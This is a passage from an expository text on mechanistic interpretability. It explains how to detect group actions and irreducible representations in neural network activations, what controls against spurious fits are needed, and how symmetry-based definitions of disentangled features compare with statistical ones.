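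So the position of an activation relative to the curve affects what the model predicts. No probe or plot could have shown this. The result doesn't show how the later layers use the curve, since many computations could give good predictions near it and bad ones elsewhere. The corresponding experiment for months of the year would compare a rotation of the circle with a straight step of the same size, at a layer where the model is still using the month.

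## How can a group action be found in a trained network?

To turn the circle of months inside a language model, we would first need a matrix that does the turning. The same problem is easier to study in image networks, because we can rotate a photograph by exactly 90 degrees and record what happens to the activations. Let h(x) be the activation vector for input x at a chosen layer, and suppose a group G acts on the inputs. For each g in G, we want a matrix M_g such that

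h(gx) = M_g h(x)

for every x. If these matrices exist, they form a group representation on the span of the activations, and we can ask which irreps it contains.

### From activations to irreps

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Record h(x) and h(gx) for many inputs x and every g in G, and work within the subspace that these vectors span.
2. For each g, find the M_g that minimises the sum of |h(gx) − M_g h(x)|² over the inputs.
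3. Measure the error on inputs that step 2 did not use.
4. Check that M_g M_k is close to M_gk for all g and k in G.
5. Count the copies of each irrep by computing (1/|G|) Σ χ̄(g) trace(M_g), summed over the group, where χ is the irrep's character.
6. Project the activations onto the part that belongs to an irrep of dimension d, using P = (d/|G|) Σ χ̄(g)M_g.
7. Transform only that part of an activation, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes as it should.

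Suppose the group is the four quarter-turns of a picture, the activations span eight dimensions, and the fitted matrices have traces 8, 2, 0 and 2. Step 5 then gives:

| Irrep | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (8 + 2 + 0 + 2)/4 = 3 |
| Changes sign | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | (8 − 2 + 0 − 2)/4 = 1 |
| Multiplies by i | 1 | i | −1 | −i | (8 − 2i − 0 + 2i)/4 = 2 |
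| Multiplies by −i | 1 | −i | −1 | i | (8 + 2i − 0 − 2i)/4 = 2 |

The last two irreps pair up into real planes that rotate by 90 degrees when the picture does. So the layer has three invariant dimensions, one dimension that changes sign, and two rotating planes, for a total of 3 + 1 + 4 = 8. If M is the matrix for a quarter-turn, (I − M²)/2 projects onto the four dimensions of the two planes. As with the weights and widths of three objects, the action doesn't determine how to divide those four dimensions into two planes.

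Traces don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so neither do the counts. But fitted matrices contain errors, so the counts may not be whole numbers. If noise shrinks the matrices for 90 and 270 degrees by a tenth, the traces become 8, 1.8, 0 and 1.8, and the first two counts become 2.9 and 1.1.

An example for step 7 is a network that reports which way an arrow points. With P = (I − M²)/2, we replace h by h + (M − I)Ph, which rotates the part of h in the two planes and leaves the other four dimensions unchanged. If the answer changes from "up" to "left", later layers use those planes to determine the direction. This test is informative only when the output should change under rotation. A classifier should recognise a cat in any orientation, so an unchanged answer could mean either that later layers handled the rotated part correctly or that they did not use it.

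### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

If activation vectors are linearly independent, there is always a linear map that swaps those of singular sentences with those of plural ones. There is also a linear map for every other permutation of the vectors, even one unrelated to the network.

Suppose we have 100 photographs, each in four orientations, and their 400 activation vectors are linearly independent. We shuffle the vectors, split them into 100 groups of four, and define a fake quarter-turn that sends each vector to the next one in its group. It might send a photograph of a cat to one of a bridge. A matrix can do this with no error. Its powers compose correctly, and its fourth power is the identity. The traces are 400, 0, 0 and 0, which give 100 copies of each of the four irreps, exactly as the real quarter-turn would. So steps 2, 4 and 5 can all succeed perfectly on a random pairing.

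Fitting a matrix M_g that maps each h(x) to h(gx) becomes informative once there are more vectors than dimensions, because some vectors are then linear combinations of others. If h(x₃) = 2h(x₁) − h(x₂), for example, M_g can exist only if h(gx₃) = 2h(gx₁) − h(gx₂) as well. A matrix fits all the pairs exactly if and only if every linear relation among the vectors h(x) also holds among the corresponding vectors h(gx). Linearly independent vectors have no such relations, so some matrix always fits them, whether or not the network has learned a group action.

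*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) states the condition for any kind of map, which is that two inputs with the same activations must still have the same activations after the transformation. For example, if the input is a pair (u, v), the layer keeps only u, and the transformation swaps the two, then a probe can read u perfectly, but no map can compute the transformed activation, v, from u. A successful probe is therefore no evidence that a map on the layer's activations can reproduce the transformation.

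Sun also points out that composition needs no separate assumption. If the matrices reproduce the activations exactly, then

M_g M_k h(x) = M_g h(kx) = h(gkx) = M_gk h(x).

A failure in step 4 therefore shows that the fitted matrices contain errors, but it cannot show that the network violates the group law. The check is still useful because small errors can grow when we apply several matrices in a row.

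The result depends mostly on steps 3 and 7. For step 3, we should hold out each test photograph in all four orientations, since a rotated copy in the training data would make the task easier. If the layer is invariant, the identity matrix already fits, so M_g has to fit better than the identity before we can say that anything rotates. We should also fit the same kind of matrix to shuffled pairs to see how much of the fit comes from the matrix's flexibility.

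An untrained network provides another control. Sun recorded how the activations of image networks change as an object's hue goes around the colour wheel. Between 84% and 88% of the variation lay in the first two frequencies, and objects of different shapes had nearly the same planes of rotation. But under one protocol, the score for this organisation was higher in an untrained network (0.976) than in the trained one (0.868). Much of the structure therefore came from the images and the architecture.

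The comparison in step 7 should include a random matrix. Sun found that a random orthogonal matrix could score higher than a correctly fitted one on a geometric measure of agreement with the true hue rotation, even though it completely destroyed the network's later behaviour.

### Rotated neurons

Sometimes we can see the matrix M_g without fitting it. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes families of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect the same pattern in different orientations. One family has ten curve detectors. When the image rotates by a tenth of a full turn, each neuron's activation moves to the next neuron, at least approximately, so M_g is a permutation matrix.

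Only the identity has a nonzero trace here, so each complex irrep of C₁₀ occurs once. This is the *regular representation*, the action of a group on functions on itself. Over the real numbers, the ten neurons' activation space splits into one invariant dimension, one dimension that changes sign, and four planes that rotate. The invariant dimension is the sum of the ten activations, which indicates a curve in any orientation. InceptionV1 does something similar when it combines curve detectors into circle detectors.

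Other families show different symmetries. Line detectors repeat after a 180-degree rotation, since a line looks the same upside down. Colour-contrast neurons vary in both hue and orientation, and shifting both by 180 degrees brings back the same neuron. Mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, are common in the middle layers. The weight from neuron a to neuron b is also close to the weight between their rotated versions, as an equivariant layer requires.

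The usual test is to find images that activate one neuron, rotate them, and check that the expected neighbour responds. The geometry fixes the permutation in advance, so it has no free entries to overfit. But Olah and colleagues chose some of their circuits for clarity, and they report families with missing members and others that don't form a group. The difference between "long-snouted" and "short-snouted" dogs, for example, doesn't correspond to any group action except the swap between the two.

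They also trained a network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design. Its accuracy was very poor, because they hadn't tuned it, but it learned counterparts of many of the same families, including curve detectors.

### Undoing a flip inside the network

Lenc and Vedaldi (2018), in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, fitted maps to whole layers and ran into overfitting. They began with a hand-designed image description, the histogram of oriented gradients, and fitted a matrix of about a million entries using 1,000 training images. Plain least squares did badly on new images. It even failed to find the exact solution for a half-turn, which only permutes the entries of this description. A method that allowed five nonzero entries per row found that solution and also did best at other angles.

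Lenc and Vedaldi then studied the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For these, the map first moves each position in the layer's grid to where the transformation puts it, then mixes the channels with a small set of weights. They inserted the map into the frozen network and trained the map to make the network classify transformed photographs correctly.

AlexNet misclassifies about 43% of ordinary test photographs, and 75% if they are flipped vertically. The learned maps removed most or all of this added error. The fully connected layers near the end were harder to correct, probably because they contain less information about position.

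Reconstruction error was a poor guide to the network's accuracy. From the third convolutional layer on, maps fitted to the activations had a smaller reconstruction error than maps trained on classification, yet the network made many more mistakes with the fitted maps. However, a map trained to restore the right answer may do so without reproducing h(gx), so its success shows that a nearly linear correction exists but not that the correction is the group action.

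Lenc and Vedaldi also counted the channels in AlexNet that they could treat as invariant without raising the error by more than 5%:

| Layer | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | 90-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer (96 channels) | 54% | 55% | 44% |
| Fifth convolutional layer (256 channels) | 99.6% | 18% | 22% |

Ordinary photographs and the altered copies used in training include left-right reflections but few upside-down scenes, which fits the difference between the columns. However, counting invariant channels can miss some invariance. If a flip swaps a left-facing and a right-facing dog detector, neither channel is invariant, but their sum is. The trace formula correctly counts this pair as one invariant dimension and one that changes sign.

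### Sparse dictionaries with a symmetry

An ordinary sparse autoencoder might learn a separate entry for every orientation of a curve, without showing that the entries are related. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) addresses this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder whose entries cover several sets of activations at once. The group consists of 16 rotations and their mirror images. The crosscoder has to predict the activations for all 32 versions of an image patch from the activation for the untransformed patch. Each dictionary entry therefore has 32 blocks, one per transformation.

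Transforming an entry means rearranging its blocks. Gorton treats two entries as related if some rearrangement of one has high cosine similarity to the other. On a layer of InceptionV1, the entries formed more distinct clusters than those of a standard sparse autoencoder, and the clusters largely matched the families researchers had already found by hand. Comparing the blocks within an entry also reveals its symmetry. An entry for curves repeats only after a rotation of 360 degrees. An entry for lines repeats after 180, so its Fourier transform over the rotation blocks has only even frequencies.

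The rearrangements compose correctly by construction, whatever the network has learned, so the evidence for a group action is how well a rearranged entry matches another learned one. Gorton shows these matches mainly through plots and a few examples. The cosines also depend on the coordinates of the activation space.

In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) trained two small autoencoders on 10,000 artificial images, each containing four simple shapes, and studied a 256-dimensional middle layer. They fit a single matrix M to predict how the activations change when the image is rotated, using M for a quarter-turn, M² for a half-turn, and so on. It explained 98.7% of the variance in the transformed activations. Using the original activations as the prediction explained 5% in the convolutional network and 49% in the other one, so the second network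 was already partly invariant.

Linear independence can't explain the good fit, because there are 10,000 images and only 256 dimensions. Using powers of one matrix also makes everything in step 4 automatic except M⁴ = I. The training objective encourages M⁴ = I on the observed activations but doesn't enforce it.

They then built a sparse autoencoder that gives all four orientations of an image the same code, reconstructs the activation for the original orientation, and applies the right power of M. They compared this autoencoder, which has 2,048 entries, with ordinary sparse autoencoders of the same size and four times the size. On 180 yes-or-no questions about the shapes, classifiers generally did better with its reconstructions than with the ordinary autoencoders' reconstructions. However, it had a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

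Some of that advantage may come from information outside the code. The encoder learns to discard the orientation, so someone has to supply the power of M, and the answers to all but eight of the 180 questions depend on how the image is turned. Erdogan and Lucic also note that they tested only small models, artificial images and one small group.

### Learning the matrices together with the network

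In *Parameter-free approximate equivariance for tasks with finite group symmetry* (Ali, Liò and Vicary, 2025), the network learns the matrices M_g. The training objective has a term for the task, terms that reward h(gx) = M_g h(x) and a corresponding change in the output, and a term for the group's defining equations, such as M⁴ = I. None of them specifies which irreps the matrices contain.

In all three experiments, Ali and colleagues found approximately a multiple of the regular representation. In a multiple of the regular representation, each irrep occurs in proportion to its dimension:

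| Group and inputs | Dimensions | Expected copies | Copies in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elements, swapping typefaces | 42 | 21, 21 | exact in three runs, off by 1 in two |
| S₃, turning and flipping handwritten digits | 30 | 5, 5, 10 | within 0.1 in three runs; 5.0, 4.2, 10.4 and 6.5, 4.8, 9.4 in the others |
| C₄, quarter-turns of small photographs | 64 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | exact in three runs, off by at most 2 in two |

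The result may not reveal much of a preference. By the formula in step 5, matrices give these proportions whenever the traces of all elements except the identity are close to zero. The fake quarter-turn had this property, and so do typical random matrices, whose traces are small compared with their size. If training started from such matrices, it may simply have kept the proportions. However, Ali and colleagues report that the eigenvalues in the S₃ experiment were uneven at first and evened out during training, which suggests that training did contribute.

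The proportions could also come from the input. A quarter-turn of a 32 × 32 picture moves every pixel, so its trace on the space of pixels is zero, and each colour channel consists of 256 copies of the regular representation. A layer could inherit these proportions even if training does not favour them. Training only on the group's equations would show how much comes from the starting matrices, and training on inputs with other proportions would test whether the input is responsible.

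Training rewarded these networks for carrying a linear action, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training produces one. Ali and colleagues call for more theory to explain the preference. Fixing the regular representation in advance raised accuracy from 80.0% to 86.8%, with no extra parameters, on pictures of two digits that were each rotated and flipped independently.

### When the matrices or the group are unknown

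The procedure assumes that we know the group acting on the inputs and that its effect on the activations is linear. The second assumption is easier to drop. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) criticises Lenc and Vedaldi's approach because it covers only affine maps (linear maps plus a shift), requires optimisation, and gives results that are hard to interpret.

In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) measure equivariance without fitting a map from h(x) to h(gx). If a layer h is equivariant, h(x) and h(gx) determine each other, whatever the map between them. Their first measure, normalised mutual information, equals 1 exactly when each determines the other.

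The measure was tested on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels. A filter that treats all directions alike scored 1 for every quarter-turn. A filter for horizontal changes in brightness scored 0.195 for a 90-degree rotation but 1 for a 180-degree rotation, which only changes the sign of its output. The sign change did not have to be specified in advance.

They also built an exactly equivariant output for which no matrix M_g exists, using squares of combinations of the original features. After a rotation, these squares involve products of two different features, which a linear map can't compute from the output. Fitted linear maps left large errors, although the output contained all the information needed. A bad linear fit therefore doesn't prove that a layer has no group action.

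Mutual information has a similar permutation problem. If no two inputs have the same activation, every pairing of activations is one-to-one, so shuffled pairs score as high as real ones. For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centred kernel alignment, which compares the dot products between all pairs of centred activations before and after the transformation. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations differ by a rotation or reflection. In most of their comparisons on images and three-dimensional point clouds, training on transformed copies of the data raised the score. However, a high score doesn't identify the action, and a linear map that stretches some directions can produce a low score.

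Finding an unknown group is much harder. Schlesinger and colleagues describe two methods. LieGG looks for continuous transformations that leave a network's output unchanged. If f(e^(tA)x) = f(x) for all t, differentiating at t = 0 gives

∇f(x)·Ax = 0

for every input x. Each input gives one linear equation for the entries of A. With 256 dimensions there are 65,536 unknown entries, so a few thousand inputs leave many solutions that may have nothing to do with the network. LieGAN instead uses adversarial training to find transformations that preserve the distribution of the data. Applied to activations, this could find too much. If the activations followed a Gaussian distribution, then after whitening every rotation would preserve it, whether or not any rotation corresponded to a change in the input.

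Erdogan and Lucic considered two more methods but used neither. MatrixNet learns a matrix for each group element, with the matrices following the group's rules. They judged it impractical for activations with around a thousand dimensions, where each matrix would have about a million entries. Latent Space Symmetry Discovery first maps the data to a new space where the action is linear, which they thought could make the activations even harder to interpret.

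For activations of ordinary size, it is more practical to propose several groups of changes to the input and run the procedure for each. Researchers found a simple spectrum for multiplication modulo a prime this way, once they tried the group of nonzero numbers under multiplication. Trying many groups makes a fit by chance more likely, so the final test should use inputs that were not used to choose the group.

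## Can symmetry define what counts as one feature?

Finding a group action in a network requires first proposing a group. A more ambitious idea is to use the group to define what counts as one feature. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) bases its definition of "disentangled" activations, which keep different properties of the world separate, on this idea. Researchers had long used the term without agreeing, for example, on whether one property could occupy several dimensions.

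### A subspace for each factor

The definition uses direct products of groups. An element of G₁ × G₂ is a pair (g₁, g₂), and pairs combine entry by entry, so transformations from different factors commute.

Let W be the set of possible states of the world and Z the activation space. Let f be the function that takes each state to the activations it produces, for instance by way of a picture. Suppose G = G₁ × … × Gₙ acts on W. The activations are disentangled with respect to this factorisation if

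- G also acts on Z;
- f is equivariant, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every g and w;
- Z splits into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ such that each Gᵢ changes only the part of an activation in Zᵢ.

They are *linearly* disentangled if G also acts on Z by linear maps.

Higgins and colleagues use the example of an object on a grid with N columns and N rows. The object can also take N colours, arranged in a circle, and when it leaves the grid at one edge it returns at the opposite edge. The group is then a product of three cyclic groups, and a suitable f is

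f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

With N = 4, an object in column 1, row 0 and colour 3 has the activation (i, 1, −i). Moving it one column to the right multiplies the first number by i, which gives (−1, 1, −i). Changing its colour by one step instead gives (i, 1, 1). Each property has its own circle, which takes two real dimensions, so the three properties take six.

An irrep of G₁ × G₂ combines one irrep of each factor. Linear disentangling means that at most one of the two is nontrivial in every irrep the representation contains. The number e^(2πi(x+c)/N) violates this condition because moving the object and recolouring it both rotate the number.

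The definition doesn't require the activations to contain any information. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, point out that a constant f satisfies it for every factorisation. So we must also require f to give different states different activations.

### Who chooses the factors?

Suppose an object has only a column x and a colour c, each with five values, and a network stores

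(e^(2πi(x+c)/5), e^(2πi(x−c)/5)).

These activations are entangled with respect to moving and recolouring, but the same group is also the product of two other cyclic groups. One moves the object right while advancing its colour, which leaves x − c unchanged. The other moves it right while turning its colour back, which leaves x + c unchanged. The same activations are therefore disentangled with respect to this factorisation.

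Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group can split in ways that mix position and colour. They call the factors that keep the two separate "natural" and hope that an agent could discover them by acting in the world, where, for example, gravity distinguishes vertical from horizontal movement. This is plausible, but then what counts as one feature depends on the agent's experience rather than on the group.

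A factorisation can also be too fine. The cyclic group of the twelve months is a product of C₃ and C₄, because a month's number is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Both factors rotate the ordinary circle of months, so with respect to this factorisation the circle is entangled. Few people would conclude that a month is really two features. (Higgins and colleagues say that every cyclic group of non-prime order can split, and give order 4 as an example. C₄ can't, since a product of two groups of order 2 has no element of order 4.)

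Rotations in space have the opposite problem, because the definition puts an object's whole orientation into one subspace where we might expect three features, one for each axis. Rotations about different axes don't commute, so the three kinds of rotation can't be factors of a direct product. For example, if an arrow points up along the z-axis, a quarter-turn about the x-axis followed by one about the y-axis leaves it pointing along the negative y-axis. In the opposite order, the same turns leave it pointing along the positive x-axis. Colour can still have its own subspace because recolouring commutes with every rotation.

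### Still pictures are not enough

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that still pictures can't determine how a group acts. In their example, an object changes colour in the order red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds have the same states and the same group, C₃, so they can produce exactly the same pictures. To tell them apart, we need to see transitions, each consisting of a picture, an action and the picture that follows.

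With three colours, the same activations still work in both worlds. If the colours lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, one step is a turn of 120 degrees in the first world and −120 degrees in the second.

With four colours, the order can affect whether a linear map can take each colour to the next. Suppose a network places red, green, blue and yellow in that order around a square centred on the origin, but the actual order is red, blue, green, yellow. No linear map works here, because red and blue are opposite vectors and a linear map must send them to opposite vectors, but the next colours, blue and green, are at right angles.

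All of this depends on linearity. As Higgins and colleagues note, if f gives every state a different activation, we can always define an action by sending each activation to the one for the next state, so equivariance alone doesn't constrain where the activations lie.

Even training on transitions doesn't by itself separate the factors. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a network on 15,000 transitions in a world where an object moves in two directions. The network learned a matrix for each action, and the researchers restricted each matrix to the subspace for its direction. The learned matrices differed from the ideal ones by a mean squared error of only about 10⁻⁴. Without the restriction, the network still learned a linear action but mixed the two directions, so the separation had come from the researchers' design.

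### What stays together inside a block

Even when the factors are settled, symmetry fixes only the block that repeated copies of an irrep span, not the individual copies. For example, the weights and widths of three objects transform in the same way, so symmetry doesn't distinguish them. The problem is worse for properties that no transformation in the group changes, such as an object's shape, size and texture. These all belong to the trivial irrep, so the group gives no reason to separate them.

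Statistics might help divide a block. In *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations*, Cohen and Welling (2014) proposed irreps as the elementary parts of an observation, instead of statistically independent factors. They relate the two by proving that if we apply uniformly random group elements to a fixed vector, its coordinates in a basis of irreps are uncorrelated.

The theorem assumes that the data sample transformations uniformly, which real images don't do, since faces are usually upright. It also requires each irreducible representation (irrep) to occur only once. The activation (cos θ, sin θ, cos θ, sin θ) contains the same irrep twice, so its first and third coordinates are perfectly correlated. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to repeated irreps, where we need it most, although we could use the correlations to choose new axes within the block of repeated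 copies.

### Two meanings of "irreducible"

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that needs no group. For them, a feature is a function that assigns a vector to each input in some subset of the inputs. A feature is *reducible* if we can rotate and shift its vectors so that their coordinates split into two parts, a and b, that satisfy one of two conditions:

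- They are *separable*: a and b are statistically independent.
- They are a *mixture*: b is zero on some of the inputs, and the remaining inputs form a separate set of points.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as a possible separable feature. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis.

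Taken literally, the mixture condition holds for any finite set of points in a plane. For example, a line through two of the seven weekday points misses the other five. Engels and colleagues therefore measure the degree to which real data are reducible, instead of applying a yes-or-no test. They compute the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around any one line, and how much information one coordinate gives about the other at the rotation that minimizes it.

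Engels and colleagues searched for multidimensional features with sparse autoencoders, which tend to represent a circle with many similar directions instead of combining two. They grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. They found the calendar circles this way, without specifying a calendar in advance.

A representation can be irreducible under a symmetry group but reducible by the statistical definition. Suppose the four seasons lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and all are equally frequent. A quarter-turn takes each season to the next and preserves no line through the origin, so the plane is irreducible under the group of quarter-turns. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each coordinate becomes ±0.71, and all four combinations are equally common. The coordinates are then independent,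 so by the statistical definition the seasons are two features.

The opposite disagreement occurs when the data link two properties that we could change separately. Suppose an object can have any of seven colours in any of seven columns, but in our data its colour number always equals its column number. The colour circle and the column circle then combine into a single circle, which can't be separated into independent coordinates. The group still has two factors, because we could repaint the object without moving it.

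| Example | Under the group | By statistical independence |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally frequent seasons on a square | one plane | two independent coordinates |
| Seven equally frequent weekdays on a circle | one plane | not separable |
| Colour and column that always match in the data | two planes | one circle, not separable |

The statistical test also depends on the coordinates of the activation space. If we double the first coordinate of every season, the square becomes a long diamond, and no rotation makes its coordinates independent, but the group's action is still irreducible. However, the statistical definition applies to any feature with enough data, even if we know of no transformation that changes it.

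### Properties without a transformation

We can turn a singular noun into its plural and back, but no similar operation exists for "is a mammal". We could replace "dog" with "lizard", but "salmon" would be just as good a counterpart.

Lee and colleagues note a similar problem with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening this direction makes the model write about the bridge. Gender has pairs such as "king" and "queen", but the bridge has no obvious counterpart.

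Neither multiplying the feature's strength nor adding to it gives us a group that connects texts without the bridge to texts about it. Multiplications by positive numbers form a group, since we can undo each one by dividing, but they never turn a strength of 0 into 1. Addition does, but strengths in a sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so we can add only zero or a positive number to every strength. Adding 3 then has no inverse, because subtracting 3 would make some strengths negative.

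The non-negative numbers under addition form a *monoid*. Like a group, a monoid has an associative operation and an identity, but its elements need not have inverses. Monoids can therefore describe irreversible changes. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of an agent eating an object, an action that no symmetry group can include.

Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, extend Higgins and colleagues' definition to such actions. They treat the world as a network of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an action. Two sequences of actions count as the same if they have the same outcome from every state. An algorithm computes a table of how the actions combine, and the table may describe a group, a monoid or some other algebra. Dean and colleagues generalise equivariance and disentangling to all these cases.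 They present the work as a mathematical foundation for later applications, so it isn't evidence about trained networks.

Two related papers suggest that products are the part of the original definition worth keeping. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) argues that disentangling depends on products, not on groups or actions. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) finds that several competing definitions describe products in different mathematical settings.

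But without inverses, we lose some of the most useful theorems. Suppose a linear map U makes words more general, taking "poodle" to "dog", "dog" to "animal", and "animal" to itself. Let u be the step from "dog" to "poodle" and v the step from "animal" to "dog". Then Uu = v and Uv = 0. In the plane spanned by u and v, the only line that U maps into itself is the one through v, so the plane is reducible but can't be split into two invariant lines. Maschke's theorem rules out such cases for finite groups. With monoids, we can therefore say what it means for activations to follow one-way changes, but we can't always divide the activation space into irreducible parts.

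### The geometry of categories

According to Lee and colleagues, the work by Park, Choe and colleagues on mammals and animals relies less on paired words. In that work, the step from a general category to a narrower one is perpendicular to the general category's vector. For example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). Adding the step from "animal" to "mammal" makes an activation more mammal-like without changing how strongly it represents an animal. This geometry doesn't require a transformation that turns mammals into birds. The right angles are weak evidence about language models, though, because nonsense categories produce them too.

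Right angles like these can also come from a symmetry in how words are used. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry to the text, and a small example shows how this could work. Suppose the co-occurrence measure is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two words in the same class, and 0.2 for words in different classes:

| Pattern over dog, cat, robin, crow | Eigenvalue |
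|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

If word embeddings are built from these patterns, the second pattern separates mammals from birds. The average animal lies along the first axis, and the step from it to the average mammal lies along the second, so the two are perpendicular. The relevant symmetries swap dog with cat, swap robin with crow, and exchange the two pairs. So the words have a useful symmetry group even though "is a mammal" has no transformation of its own.

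This depends on the classes having the same size. With three mammals and two birds, we can only reorder words within each class. The trivial irrep then occurs twice, once for each class, and the symmetry no longer determines which axis separates mammals from birds.

### Binding fillers to roles

Some information depends on how parts are arranged, and adding a vector for each part loses it. For example, the sequences 2, 7 and 7, 2 give the same sum. Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that networks solve this problem by binding each *filler*, such as a digit, to a *role*, such as its position. The paper uses tensor product representations, an older method for storing structures in vectors.

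If f is the filler's vector and r the role's vector, their binding is the matrix f rᵀ, whose entries are all the products of an entry of f with an entry of r. The whole structure is the sum of these matrices. Let the digit 2 be (1, 0) and the digit 7 be (1, 1), and let the roles be r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (1, 1). Listing each matrix row by row, we get

- 2, 7: (1, 0; 0, 0) + (1, 1; 1, 1) = (2, 1; 1, 1);
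- 7, 2: (1, 0; 1, 0) + (1, 1; 0, 0) = (2, 1; 1, 0).

We read a position by multiplying the matrix by a vector u whose dot product with that position's role vector is 1 and with the other role vector is 0. For the first position, u₁ = (1, −1), and multiplying the first matrix by u₁ gives (1, 0), the digit 2. For the second position, u₂ = (0, 1), which gives (1, 1), the digit 7. Such vectors always exist if the role vectors are linearly independent.

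Zhang and McCoy tested whether a sum of bindings, followed by a fitted linear map and a shift, can reproduce a network's activations. For small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six symbols, this reconstruction explained about 94% of the variance. When they gave the reconstructed activations to the rest of the network, the output was correct 99.97% of the time.

They also tried sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The reconstruction explained over 90% of the variance in three text-embedding models and over 60% in three language models, including Qwen3-8B. The same fit reproduced other methods. Replacing one digit adds the same vector whatever the other digits are, which explains analogies between sequences, and reading out a role gives a linear probe.

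These results are good evidence that each part of a sequence contributes separately to the activations, but weaker evidence of binding. With 20 symbols and six positions, there are only 120 symbol–position pairs. If the filler and role vectors are each linearly independent, the fitted linear map can give every pair its own arbitrary vector, even if the network has nothing that represents "7" in general. A stricter test would fit the map without any sequence that has 7 in the third position, then use it to predict the activations for those sequences. Zhang and McCoy also chose the fillers and roles by hand, for inputs with a fixed structure.

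Filler-role binding raises a further difficulty for the definition of Higgins and colleagues. Suppose one group permutes the symbols and another permutes the positions. Both groups act on the same subspace of bound vectors, through combined irreps, which linear disentangling rules out. If we instead use a separate group for each position, which changes only the symbol there, each position can have its own subspace. Whether the same activations count as disentangled therefore depends on which groups we choose.

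### Does every feature have a group?

A defender of groups could reply that every property has a symmetry group. For "is a mammal", the group consists of all permutations of the animals that send mammals to mammals and non-mammals to non-mammals. We can recover the property from this group, since two animals belong to the same class exactly when some permutation in the group takes one to the other.

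But we need to know which animals are mammals before we can write the group down, so the group only restates the property. In contrast, we can rotate a photograph or advance a date by a month without knowing how a network represents either, and then check how the network responds.

A theory based on groups acting on the world therefore probably covers only one kind of feature, in which a known rule changes the value and another change undoes it. Positions, orientations, hues and dates are of this kind. Categories and named objects generally aren't, and describing the structure of a sentence also requires an account of what fills each role.

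The groups that Yao and colleagues use apply more widely because they act on the coordinates of activation space. We can ask whether a claim about the direction that represents the Golden Gate Bridge would still hold after a change of coordinates, even if no transformation of the world turns the bridge into something else.
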